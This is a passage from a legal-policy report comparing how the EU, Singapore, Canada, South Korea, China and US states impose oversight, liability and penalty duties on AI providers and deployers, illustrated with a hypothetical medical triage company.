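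A liability cap weakens deterrence in the same way as a shortage of assets, because even a rich operator can ignore losses above the cap. Victims could still bring other claims, such as product-liability claims, so the cap did not necessarily limit an operator's total liability.

Operators of listed systems would also need liability insurance up to the level of the caps, to cover damage they couldn't pay for themselves. This might also encourage oversight if insurers charged less to operators with good programmes. However, the European Parliament acknowledged that insurers had little data on AI risks to help them design or price their policies.

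For all other AI systems, liability depended on fault, but the operator had to disprove it. The operator could show that the system had been activated without its knowledge, despite all reasonable measures to prevent this. Alternatively, it could prove due diligence in choosing a suitable system, putting it into operation properly, monitoring it and regularly installing all available updates. According to a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles), operators who regularly monitored the system and reported irregularities to the manufacturer would be presumed to have taken due care in running it.

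These steps amounted to a rudimentary oversight programme, though they did not require anyone to have the power to stop the system. They were also rather rigid, because the operator had to prove every step. On a literal reading, a missed update could make the operator liable for an accident that the update would not have prevented. The article even covered the owner of a robot lawnmower, although the same recital said that consumers should have lighter duties than professionals.

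Both rules applied only once harm had occurred. Operators of systems on the high-risk list were strictly liable for that harm (design D), so diligence was no defence. Operators of other systems could defend themselves by proving that they had taken precautions, which resembled design C in civil form.

### How the draft would treat the triage company

The triage company built its system and is its only operator. When a sole operator is also the producer, the draft regulation would take precedence over the EU's product-liability directive, so the regulation would govern the company's liability.

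It is doubtful whether the system would have counted as high-risk. A recital contrasts a machine operating among strangers in a public square with surgery in a hospital, where the people affected have usually consented. Users of the triage service choose to type in their symptoms, so they are closer to the surgical patients, but few would expect to be advised to rest during a heart attack.

If the system stayed off the list and a woman suffered lasting heart damage after following its advice, she would have to prove that the advice caused her injury, but not that the company was at fault. The company would have to show that it had monitored the system, and it could not, because nobody sampled the answers or read the complaints. National law would determine her compensation, and the €2 million cap would not apply.

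If the system were on the list of high-risk systems, the company would be liable even if it employed hundreds of reviewers, but an injured patient could claim no more than €2 million under the regulation. A badly injured patient might therefore recover more from a careless operator if the system were not listed.

The resolution also called for strict liability for unlisted systems that had repeatedly caused serious incidents, but the draft articles contain no such rule. A woman who ignored the advice, called an ambulance and recovered would have no claim under any of these rules.

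### The trouble with the back-end operator

The result is less clear if an ambulance service licenses the system. The service would be the front-end operator. The AI company keeps updating the model, so it looks like a back-end operator. But it is also the manufacturer, and the draft excluded back-end operators that the product-liability directive already covered.

Gerhard Wagner (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, objected that, because the back-end operator is often the manufacturer, the new category causes needless friction with product-liability law. Herbert Zech, in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, likewise found that the draft did not settle manufacturers' responsibility.

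The objection is strong for AI services, which one company commonly builds, hosts and updates. A patient's lawyer would have to begin by arguing about which law applied, when it was uncertain whether software counted as a product. The European Parliament asked for a revised directive that would treat back-end operators as producers. That would have solved the problem, but it would also have made the separate category largely redundant. Voss's first draft was simpler. It covered only the person who decides to use the system and left the back-end operator to the rules for producers.

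Wagner also warned that the fault-based rule for ordinary systems would force some member states to give up laws more generous to victims. A recital preserved stricter national laws, but the article itself did not mention them, so courts would have had to decide how much protection remained.

Despite these criticisms, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for its Legal Affairs Committee, again recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, this time with a single responsible operator. This would at least spare victims disputes over who is the frontend operator and who is the backend operator.

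### Why negligence fits AI badly

Criminal law usually deals with unintended harm through negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The designers of a model that learns from data often cannot predict how it will respond to a new case, and its users can predict even less. They all know that it will sometimes fail, as any machine does, but a court may require them to have foreseen something more specific. A large system also has many contributors, from the people who label the training data to the managers who set the launch date. Their small mistakes may combine into an accident that none of them could have expected.

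This argument is more convincing for an individual engineer than for the triage company. Nobody can predict which patient will get the wrong answer, but missed emergencies are an obvious danger of triage, and physicians can use test cases to measure how often they occur. The company's decision to employ no reviewers is also much easier to trace than a fault in the model.

Having a person watch the system constantly, and holding that person responsible, is an unreliable safeguard because people are bad at passive monitoring, especially of a machine that nearly always works, and they may have only seconds to understand a problem and act. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers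 poorly and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

A duty to supervise is fair only if the supervisor has the training and time to intervene. Constant supervision of the triage service would also be expensive. If each of the 20 million users asked one question a month and a clinician spent a minute on each answer, the company would need about 2,000 full-time clinicians. Reviewing a random sample of 3,000 answers would take 50 hours and show roughly how often the system errs, but reviewers would usually find a dangerous answer too late to help the patient who received it.

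### Singapore considers criminal offences

The Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021) looked for alternatives to ordinary negligence. It started partly from two offences that a government-appointed committee had drafted for discussion in 2018.

One proposed offence would punish rash or negligent conduct in writing, changing or running a program if it endangered life or was likely to injure someone. It would also cover anyone who negligently failed to guard against probable danger to life from a program under their care. The maximum penalty would be a year in prison and a fine of S$5,000, even if nobody was hurt. The offence comes close to design B, which requires both a missing oversight programme and concrete danger, and it could apply to the triage company, which has the authority to switch its system off. But a company could only be fined,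 and S$5,000 is far less than the cost of employing one clinician.

The companion offence covered a program whose output is likely to injure someone or to endanger or annoy the public. It would punish a person in charge who "knowingly omits to take reasonable steps" to prevent this. The triage company might argue that it knew of no problem because it had read no complaints.

The Singapore Academy of Law thought these offences would help identify who is responsible, but found them unclear about the precautions expected. It also thought developers might keep useful systems out of Singapore for fear of prosecution. It therefore advised limiting any such offence to specified high-risk uses, or defining the duties more precisely. The 2018 committee had itself called legislation premature, partly because Singapore would have been the first country to adopt such rules and might have discouraged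 leading AI companies.

Another option was to copy workplace-safety law, which in Singapore, as in Britain, requires employers to take reasonably practicable precautions. The duty would fall on the organisation best placed to control the AI system, for instance because it alone can diagnose faults and send out updates. Prosecutors would have to establish a basic case that the organisation had breached its duty, but would not have to prove the precise cause of the failure inside the model. The organisation would then have to show that it had done what was reasonably practicable.

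The Singapore Academy of Law regarded this as a heavy burden that only exceptional risks would justify. It discussed the model mainly for cases in which an AI system had already killed or seriously injured someone, although the British duty applies before that point. It endorsed no single option and expected that regulators' fines and licence suspensions would often be enough.

### The Commission chooses product safety

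In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, modelled on product-safety law. Companies must meet set requirements before a high-risk system goes on the market, and authorities can act on a breach without waiting for an injury. The Commission left liability to a separate initiative, planned for the third quarter of 2022 according to *Liability for artificial intelligence* (Cambridge University Press). The proposals it published that September focused on producers and on making fault easier to prove, and did not include strict liability for operators. The Commission later withdrew the directive on fault.

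## 2021 to 2026: AI statutes make oversight a legal duty

The European Union adopted the AI Act in June 2024, three years after the Commission proposed it. South Korea, California and New York passed narrower laws within the next eighteen months. All of these laws require some companies to run at least part of an oversight programme, and authorities can act against a company that fails to do so even if no one has been harmed. Canada's government wanted to make the same failure a criminal offence, but its bill lapsed. The most detailed duties, those in the AI Act for high-risk systems, still did not apply in December 2026.

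### What European providers must do

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must repeat these steps as evidence comes in from users. It must also test the system against thresholds it chose in advance, and the remaining risk must be "acceptable", which the Act does not define.

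*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) describes Article 9 as a backstop. A system could meet the Act's other requirements, on matters such as training data and accuracy, and still be dangerous, so Article 9 requires the provider to look for the dangers that remain. The paper analyses the 2021 draft. The final text limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If an understaffed hospital ignores the warnings of a well-designed system, the provider has not necessarily breached Article 9.

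Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can supervise it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, resist trusting it too much, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, stresses that having a human present is not enough to satisfy this article. He adds that a regulator can check whether a company appointed and trained a supervisor, but not whether the supervisor could catch a mistake. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but he seems right that a regulator can't check a supervisor's alertness. The power to stop the system is easier to check, because an inspector can ask the employee on duty to switch it off.

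Article 17 comes closest to requiring a full oversight programme. The provider must have a written quality management system that covers design, testing, data, monitoring after launch, incident reports, dealings with regulators, and the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, says the effort should be proportionate to the provider's size and lets small and medium-sized firms meet some of the requirements in a simplified way. This partly answers the objection that a small firm with careful engineers could be liable for having no formal policy. Such a firm still needs a written document, though a short one may be enough.

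### What deployers must do

A hospital or bank that uses someone else's high-risk system has lighter duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It must monitor the system and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses one of the listed high-risk systems to help make decisions about them.

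A deployer must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. These duties apply even if nobody has been injured, but they depend on someone at the deployer noticing the danger, so they achieve little if the deployer neglects its duty to monitor.

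Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the Act, mentions public authorities and deployers that evaluate people's creditworthiness or price their insurance. The duty also covers private companies that provide public services. In the assessment, the deployer identifies the groups that the system could harm, describes the human oversight, and explains what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Since the 2026 amendment, a deployer can reuse parts of its existing data-protection assessment. None of the articles discussed here, including Article 27, requires an ethics committee.

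### European fines

Under Article 99 of the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider or deployer that breaches its main duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority has to prove the breach, but not that the system harmed or endangered anyone, so these rules follow design A, which penalises the missing programme alone. The size of the fine depends partly on any damage, the number of people affected and the company's negligence.

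For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendment extended this concession to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and, as a rule, a turnover of no more than €150 million. The maximum for a company with 400 staff and a turnover of €100 million therefore fell from €15 million to €3 million.

Article 27 is not on the list of duties that carry these maximum fines, so the penalty for skipping a rights assessment normally depends on national law. But for the systems it supervises, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, may fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act.

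The amendment gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises, order a company to preserve documents and make a company's promises legally binding. It can also make a company pay up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply. Medical devices are among the exceptions, so if OpenAI offered ChatGPT Health in the EU, the AI Office would supervise it unless it counted as a medical device, in which case national authorities would.

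Member states write their own rules on penalties within this framework, and Italy has added a criminal offence.

### The postponement of 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. Duties for the listed uses, such as recruitment and emergency triage, now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general start date did not change.

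High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are also exempt until their design changes significantly. One unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption suits software less well than it suits machines that leave the factory in their final form. A software provider that corrects a dangerous fault might have to redesign the system, and would then take on all the duties at once. A provider that leaves the fault alone keeps its exemption, although it could still face a negligence claim.

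One rule in the amendment already penalises missing safeguards. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers any other system for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The European Union gives filters, refusal training and abuse detection as examples of such measures.

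A provider that breaks this rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The wording suggests that an authority could prove a breach by testing the system, without finding a victim. The rule is narrow but already applies, and a provider cannot comply with it through paperwork alone.

### General-purpose models in Europe

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", chiefly those above the Act's computing threshold. Providers must evaluate the model, partly by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce Europe-wide risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

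The article does not specify who in the company should do this work. Companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 agree to write a safety framework and assign responsibility for risk to particular people and bodies. According to the European Union, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on one that the Commission has judged adequate. The code is therefore not quite a safe harbour, since a company that follows it may still have to argue that it met the law.

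### Canada's lapsed offences

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The original text, which AGORA archives as *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022), covered anyone who designed, developed or supplied an AI system, or managed its operation, in international or interprovincial trade.

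The original bill would have required those responsible for a "high-impact system" to establish measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output. They would also have had to monitor whether the measures worked, keep records, and notify the minister if the system caused or was likely to cause material harm. A company that supplied or ran such a system would have had to publish a plain description of it. The bill did not require human oversight. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm.

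Section 30 made it a crime to neglect these duties. It applied to anyone who "contravenes any of sections 6 to 12", which contained them. The prosecution would have had to prove that the accused was responsible for a high-impact system and had failed to take a required measure, but not that any harm had resulted, so the offence followed design A. A company could be fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. Individuals could also be fined, but not imprisoned, under this section.

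The accused had a defence if it could establish that it "exercised due diligence to prevent the commission of the offence". Canadian courts have divided the burden of proof this way for regulatory offences since a pollution case in 1978. A company with no programme probably could not have used the defence. It would have been more useful to a company whose programme had a gap, or one that had taken careful advice and wrongly concluded that its system was not high-impact.

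Section 39 contained a separate and more serious offence. It applied to a person who, without lawful excuse, made an AI system available "knowing that or being reckless as to whether" its use was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm, or substantial damage to property. The offence also required that "the use of the system causes such harm or damage". Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022) confirms that serious harm had to be both likely and actually caused. A company faced a fine of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, and an individual could go to prison for just under five years.

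The two offences in the Canadian bill complemented each other. An offence that requires awareness, as section 39 did, gives companies a reason not to look for problems, as the first section of this report explained. A company that chose not to look would have escaped section 39 more easily but been guilty under section 30.

The bill's main weakness was that it left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, so Parliament was being asked to create a crime without knowing whom it would cover. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* points out that the bill did not define "serious harm" either.

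The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent a parliamentary committee amendments that addressed part of this criticism. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows the old and new wording together. The new version listed seven classes of use, including employment decisions, policing, and health care or emergency services, and required features that permit human oversight. Anyone managing a general-purpose system would have had to ensure that people oversaw it, and to stop it if they found that it had caused serious harm or that its safeguards against such harm did not work.

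The bill was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) records that it did not become law. Canadian courts therefore never had the chance to decide how much diligence an AI company must show.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of duties: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety measures for the most advanced models, and broader obligations for high-impact systems. The Act defines high-impact AI as systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, such as health care, energy, transport, recruitment and lending.

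A company that offers high-impact AI, or a product or service that uses it, must have a risk management plan, a plan for protecting users, and people who supervise the system. It must be able to explain the system's results and main criteria as far as is technically possible, and it must keep records of what it has done. It must also try to assess the system's impact on basic rights, though the law does not strictly require the assessment itself.

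The safety duties for advanced models depend on the amount of computing used in training and some further criteria. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system could fall under both these duties and the high-impact ones. At first no system fell under both, because the government believed that no existing model met the criteria for the safety duties, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

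The Act also mentions ethics committees, which is unusual for an AI statute. Companies and research bodies may set one up to check whether they follow the government's ethics principles, but the Act does not require them to. A committee must include at least one outsider and cannot be all men or all women.

South Korea caps fines at 30 million won, about $20,000. Asia News Network reports that the ministry can fine only companies that ignore a corrective order, while Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists failure to tell users about AI and failure to appoint a domestic representative as grounds. Neither source lists a missing risk management plan, so for high-impact duties the ministry must first order the company to comply and can fine it only if it refuses. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which would cost most companies far more than the fine.

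The government is holding back from using most of these powers for at least the first year. The law firm Shin & Kim writes that this grace period covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. The US International Trade Administration writes that the ministry may still act if there is serious social harm, such as a death or a human rights violation. The statute also allows officials to intervene before anyone is injured, but they have mostly agreed not to do so during the grace period.

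### China's compulsory committees

China is the main country that requires ethics committees by law. Its general rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. Those working in fields such as life sciences, medicine and AI must form a committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive matters. The committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in the technology, ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation.

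The committee reviews a project before it begins and can reject it or demand changes. It then checks approved projects, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or end them. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These projects include highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings that involve safety or health risks, which would probably include the triage service.

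In 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued trial measures specifically for AI, after consulting on a draft in August 2025. The measures apply the committee system to AI research and development, and direct reviewers to consider issues such as fairness, controllability and whether someone can be held responsible for the results. An organisation can have a specialised ethics centre do the review.

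A Chinese committee has more formal authority than the voluntary boards at Google and Axon, because management cannot lawfully proceed with a reviewable project that the committee has rejected. The sanctions are less precise, as the general rules provide for warnings, orders to correct or suspend the work, and recovery of research funds, but leave heavier penalties to other laws. The duties also apply mainly to research and development, so they are less suited to a company that buys a finished system and runs it badly.

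### American states

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI companies to run an oversight programme. Colorado passed the first broad state law in May 2024. It covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. Deployers would have needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment, and the attorney general could have sought up to $20,000 per violation. A company that complied would have been presumed to have used reasonable care.

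The Colorado law addressed only discrimination, so a triage system that missed heart attacks equally often in every group of patients would not have breached it.

Colorado delayed the law until June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it. The new version, due to apply from January 2027, drops the requirements for a risk management programme and an impact assessment. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system influences an important decision, explain an unfavourable result, and give them a chance to correct their data and ask for a human review. These duties help individuals who know that a decision went against them, but do not require anyone at the company to check how the system performs overall.

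California instead regulated the most advanced models. Its first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to write a safety protocol, build in the ability to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. The largest fines, which for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, would have applied if the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The imminent-threat condition resembles design B, a missing programme plus concrete danger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings.

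A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff follow it.

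These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets the company decide most of what its framework says, but requires it to follow what it publishes. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the framework gives a role to an internal safety team, like those that Microsoft and OpenAI dissolved, the company now has to maintain that role or publicly explain the change. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise as little as possible.

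Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that made it resemble the Californian law. It takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise them. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The new maximums are very small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

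### The laws compared

| Law | Programme | Sanction for not having it | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Risk management, human oversight, quality management | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal from the market | A |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (enforceable since August 2026) | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | A |
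| Canada, section 30 (lapsed) | Risk measures, monitoring, records | Criminal fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of revenue | A, with a due-diligence defence |
| Canada, section 39 (lapsed) | None | Criminal fine of up to C$25 million or 5% of revenue; prison for individuals | None of the four: harm plus knowledge or recklessness |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Risk plan, user protection, human supervision | Corrective order, then up to 30 million won | A, but only after an order |
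| China, ethics review | Ethics committee, review of projects | Warning, correction or suspension | A |
| Colorado, 2024 law (replaced) | Risk management and impact assessment against discrimination | Up to $20,000 per violation | A |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits | Up to 10% of training compute cost for a first violation | Close to B |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation | A |
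| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | A |

Under the Canadian offence in section 39, the prosecution would have had to prove the company's state of mind, whereas under design C the company has to prove that it took precautions.

### The triage company in Europe and South Korea

If the triage company operated in the EU in December 2026, very little of the AI Act would apply to it. It would have to take some measures to help its staff understand AI, but the 2026 amendment weakened this duty, and the company would not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. If its app counts as a medical device, the rules for such devices already apply.

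The position changes in December 2027 if the service counts as an emergency triage system, or in August 2028 if it is high-risk only because it is a medical device that needs outside certification. From then on the company would breach several articles. It could not show under Article 9 that it had evaluated the danger of telling people with heart attacks to rest. Its quality management system would lack a working procedure for monitoring or incidents. A stop button might satisfy part of Article 14, which concerns the system's design, but Article 17 would still require the company to specify who was responsible for using it.

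The authority could act without finding an injured patient. The company has 400 staff and a turnover of €100 million, so it would face a fine of at most €3 million, less than a tenth of the £30 million a year that clinical reviewers cost in the earlier example. The fine alone might not persuade it to hire them, but the authority could also order it to correct the system, its only product, or withdraw it from the market.

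All this assumes that the exemption for older systems does not apply. The service already has 20 million users, so it will be on the market before the duties begin. If the company never changes the design significantly, it can keep operating the service without an oversight programme. A company that retrains its model on new medical evidence would be more likely to lose the exemption, although the Act is not entirely clear about which changes are significant.

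As a deployer, an ambulance service that licensed the system would need trained dispatchers with authority to overrule it, and would have to stop using it if they found that it was missing emergencies. A public ambulance service would also have to assess the system's effect on patients' rights. The exemption for systems intended for public authorities ends in August 2030, so a version made for ambulance services would have to comply by then even if its design never changed.

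In South Korea, these duties already exist. A service that gives the public emergency medical advice could significantly affect people's lives, so it is probably high-impact AI, though this depends on how it fits the listed health care fields. The company would need a risk plan and human supervisors, and it has neither. However, the ministry would normally not investigate in 2026, because no patient is known to have been harmed.

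If a patient died after following the advice, the ministry could invoke the exception for serious social harm and order the company to appoint supervisors. The company would face a fine only if it refused, and 30 million won is less than a clinician's annual salary. A suspension order would be a much more serious threat.

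## How product-safety and product-liability law compare

AI statutes such as the EU AI Act let regulators fine a company, but they generally give an injured patient no right to compensation. She would have to claim it under product-liability or ordinary negligence law, which apply after harm has occurred. Separate product-safety laws set requirements that a product must meet before it goes on sale and allow authorities to order a recall.

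Product-safety and product-liability cases mostly depend on whether the product was unsafe, whereas an oversight duty concerns how the operator runs its organisation. A company may happen to sell a safe product without having any reviewers, or a defective one despite having a large safety department.

### Product safety

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024, when it replaced a 2001 directive, as the law firm SZA explains in *Die neue EU Produktsicherheitsverordnung und Produkthaftungsrichtlinie* (2024). Under it, companies may sell only safe consumer products. A manufacturer must analyse the risks before sale, investigate complaints and keep a register of them. If it finds a product is dangerous, it must tell the authorities and, where necessary, recall the product. Online marketplaces must register with Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous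 products, according to Hengeler Mueller's *Das neue Produktsicherheitsgesetz*.

These duties overlap with what an oversight programme would do. The triage company, for example, could hardly meet the duty to investigate complaints, because it does not read them. But the regulation only fills gaps left by more specialised laws, and it is somewhat unclear whether it covers standalone software, because it defines a product as an "item". If the triage app is a medical device, stricter rules on clinical evidence and incident reporting apply instead.

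Since 11 September 2026, software makers have also had reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a security flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours. These duties apply even if nobody has been harmed. But the deadlines run only from when the company becomes aware of the problem, so this duty too depends on someone looking for problems.

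### The new Product Liability Directive

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, updates those rules for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The rule is narrower than design D, strict liability for harm, because a product can cause harm without being defective.

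The directive settles an old dispute by defining software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, even if it charges nothing. Open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

Information does not count as a product, and AI companies may try to use this exception. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a woman who had a toxic reaction after following a health tip in an Austrian newspaper. The column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper defective. The triage company could argue that it too only gives advice, but this looks weak because its software processes each patient's symptoms and produces an answer for that patient. No court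 has yet decided the point under the new directive.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not count, so someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system has no claim. Member states may not cap compensation, whereas the European Parliament's 2020 draft capped it at €2 million for death or injury.

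The directive also leaves out most deployers. An ambulance service that licenses the triage system does not count as its manufacturer unless it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. If the service's dispatchers ignored obvious errors for months, an injured patient would have to sue the service under national negligence law.

### When an AI system is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, safety regulations and any ability of the product to keep learning after sale. It must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smoke alarm, and a triage service that fails to recognise a heart attack is similar.

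A warning does not make a dangerous product safe, so the company could not escape liability by telling users to consult a doctor. Neither a competitor's better product nor a later update proves a defect. The directive does not specify an acceptable error rate. Doctors also miss heart attacks, and courts will have to decide whether to compare the system with a doctor, a telephone nurse or another AI system.

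### Control after the sale

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This made sense for a kettle but not for software that its maker updates every week. The new directive removes the defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates.

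If an update causes the triage system to miss strokes, the company is liable for the resulting injuries, even if it never notices the fault. This gives the company a reason to keep monitoring its product, although the directive imposes no duty to monitor it or even to supply updates.

The manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. That knowledge includes the most advanced accessible to anyone, so the company's own ignorance does not matter. The defence would fail for the triage company, because physicians with a few dozen written cases could have found the problem.

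### Evidence and presumptions

A patient cannot see a company's test results and might not understand them if she could. The directive therefore requires the company to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible. A court can order the company to compile its data and present them in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), warns companies that many member states do not protect in-house lawyers' communications from disclosure.

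Courts must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, courts must presume causation as well. If proof would be excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, they must also presume a defect, causation or both once the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. She does not need to explain how the AI system works. The company may rebut all of these presumptions.

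This directive comes closest to an oversight duty in its presumption that a product is defective if it does not meet safety requirements. The presumption applies only when the product itself does not meet them. It would cover a system that keeps no logs, once the EU AI Act's logging requirement applies. A company that has appointed nobody to read complaints breaches a rule about its organisation, and it is doubtful whether a patient could use that breach to have a court presume that the software was defective.

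The disclosure rule inadvertently favours companies that keep few records. A company that reviews 3,000 answers a week creates a record of its own mistakes, which injured patients can then demand, while the triage company has no such record. The presumptions for difficult cases may partly offset this advantage, but they do not remove it.

### Uneven national laws

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. With fewer than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft legislation. Seven more had taken initial steps, and the other five had made no known progress.

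The German Bundestag passed its law in the week of 8 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

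National laws will also differ somewhat. Finland will keep manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Sweden have drafted easier tests for the presumptions in difficult cases, although the directive does not expressly allow this.

The old rules still govern products put on the market before December 2026, including the triage service, so a patient might have to argue under those rules that software is a product at all. A substantial modification brings the system under the new rules, and the European Parliament and Council say that an update or an AI system's continuous learning can amount to one. Unless safety law sets another threshold, a change counts only if it alters or increases the risk and also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee. A company that never assessed its risks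 would struggle to show that it had foreseen the change.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, on fault-based liability, to cover claims that product liability does not. Victims could have used it against professional users of AI as well as manufacturers, and possibly for discrimination or purely financial losses (Hacker, 2023, *The European AI Liability Directives*). The directive would have made claims easier to prove without creating new grounds for liability. National law would still have determined who was at fault and what damage counted.

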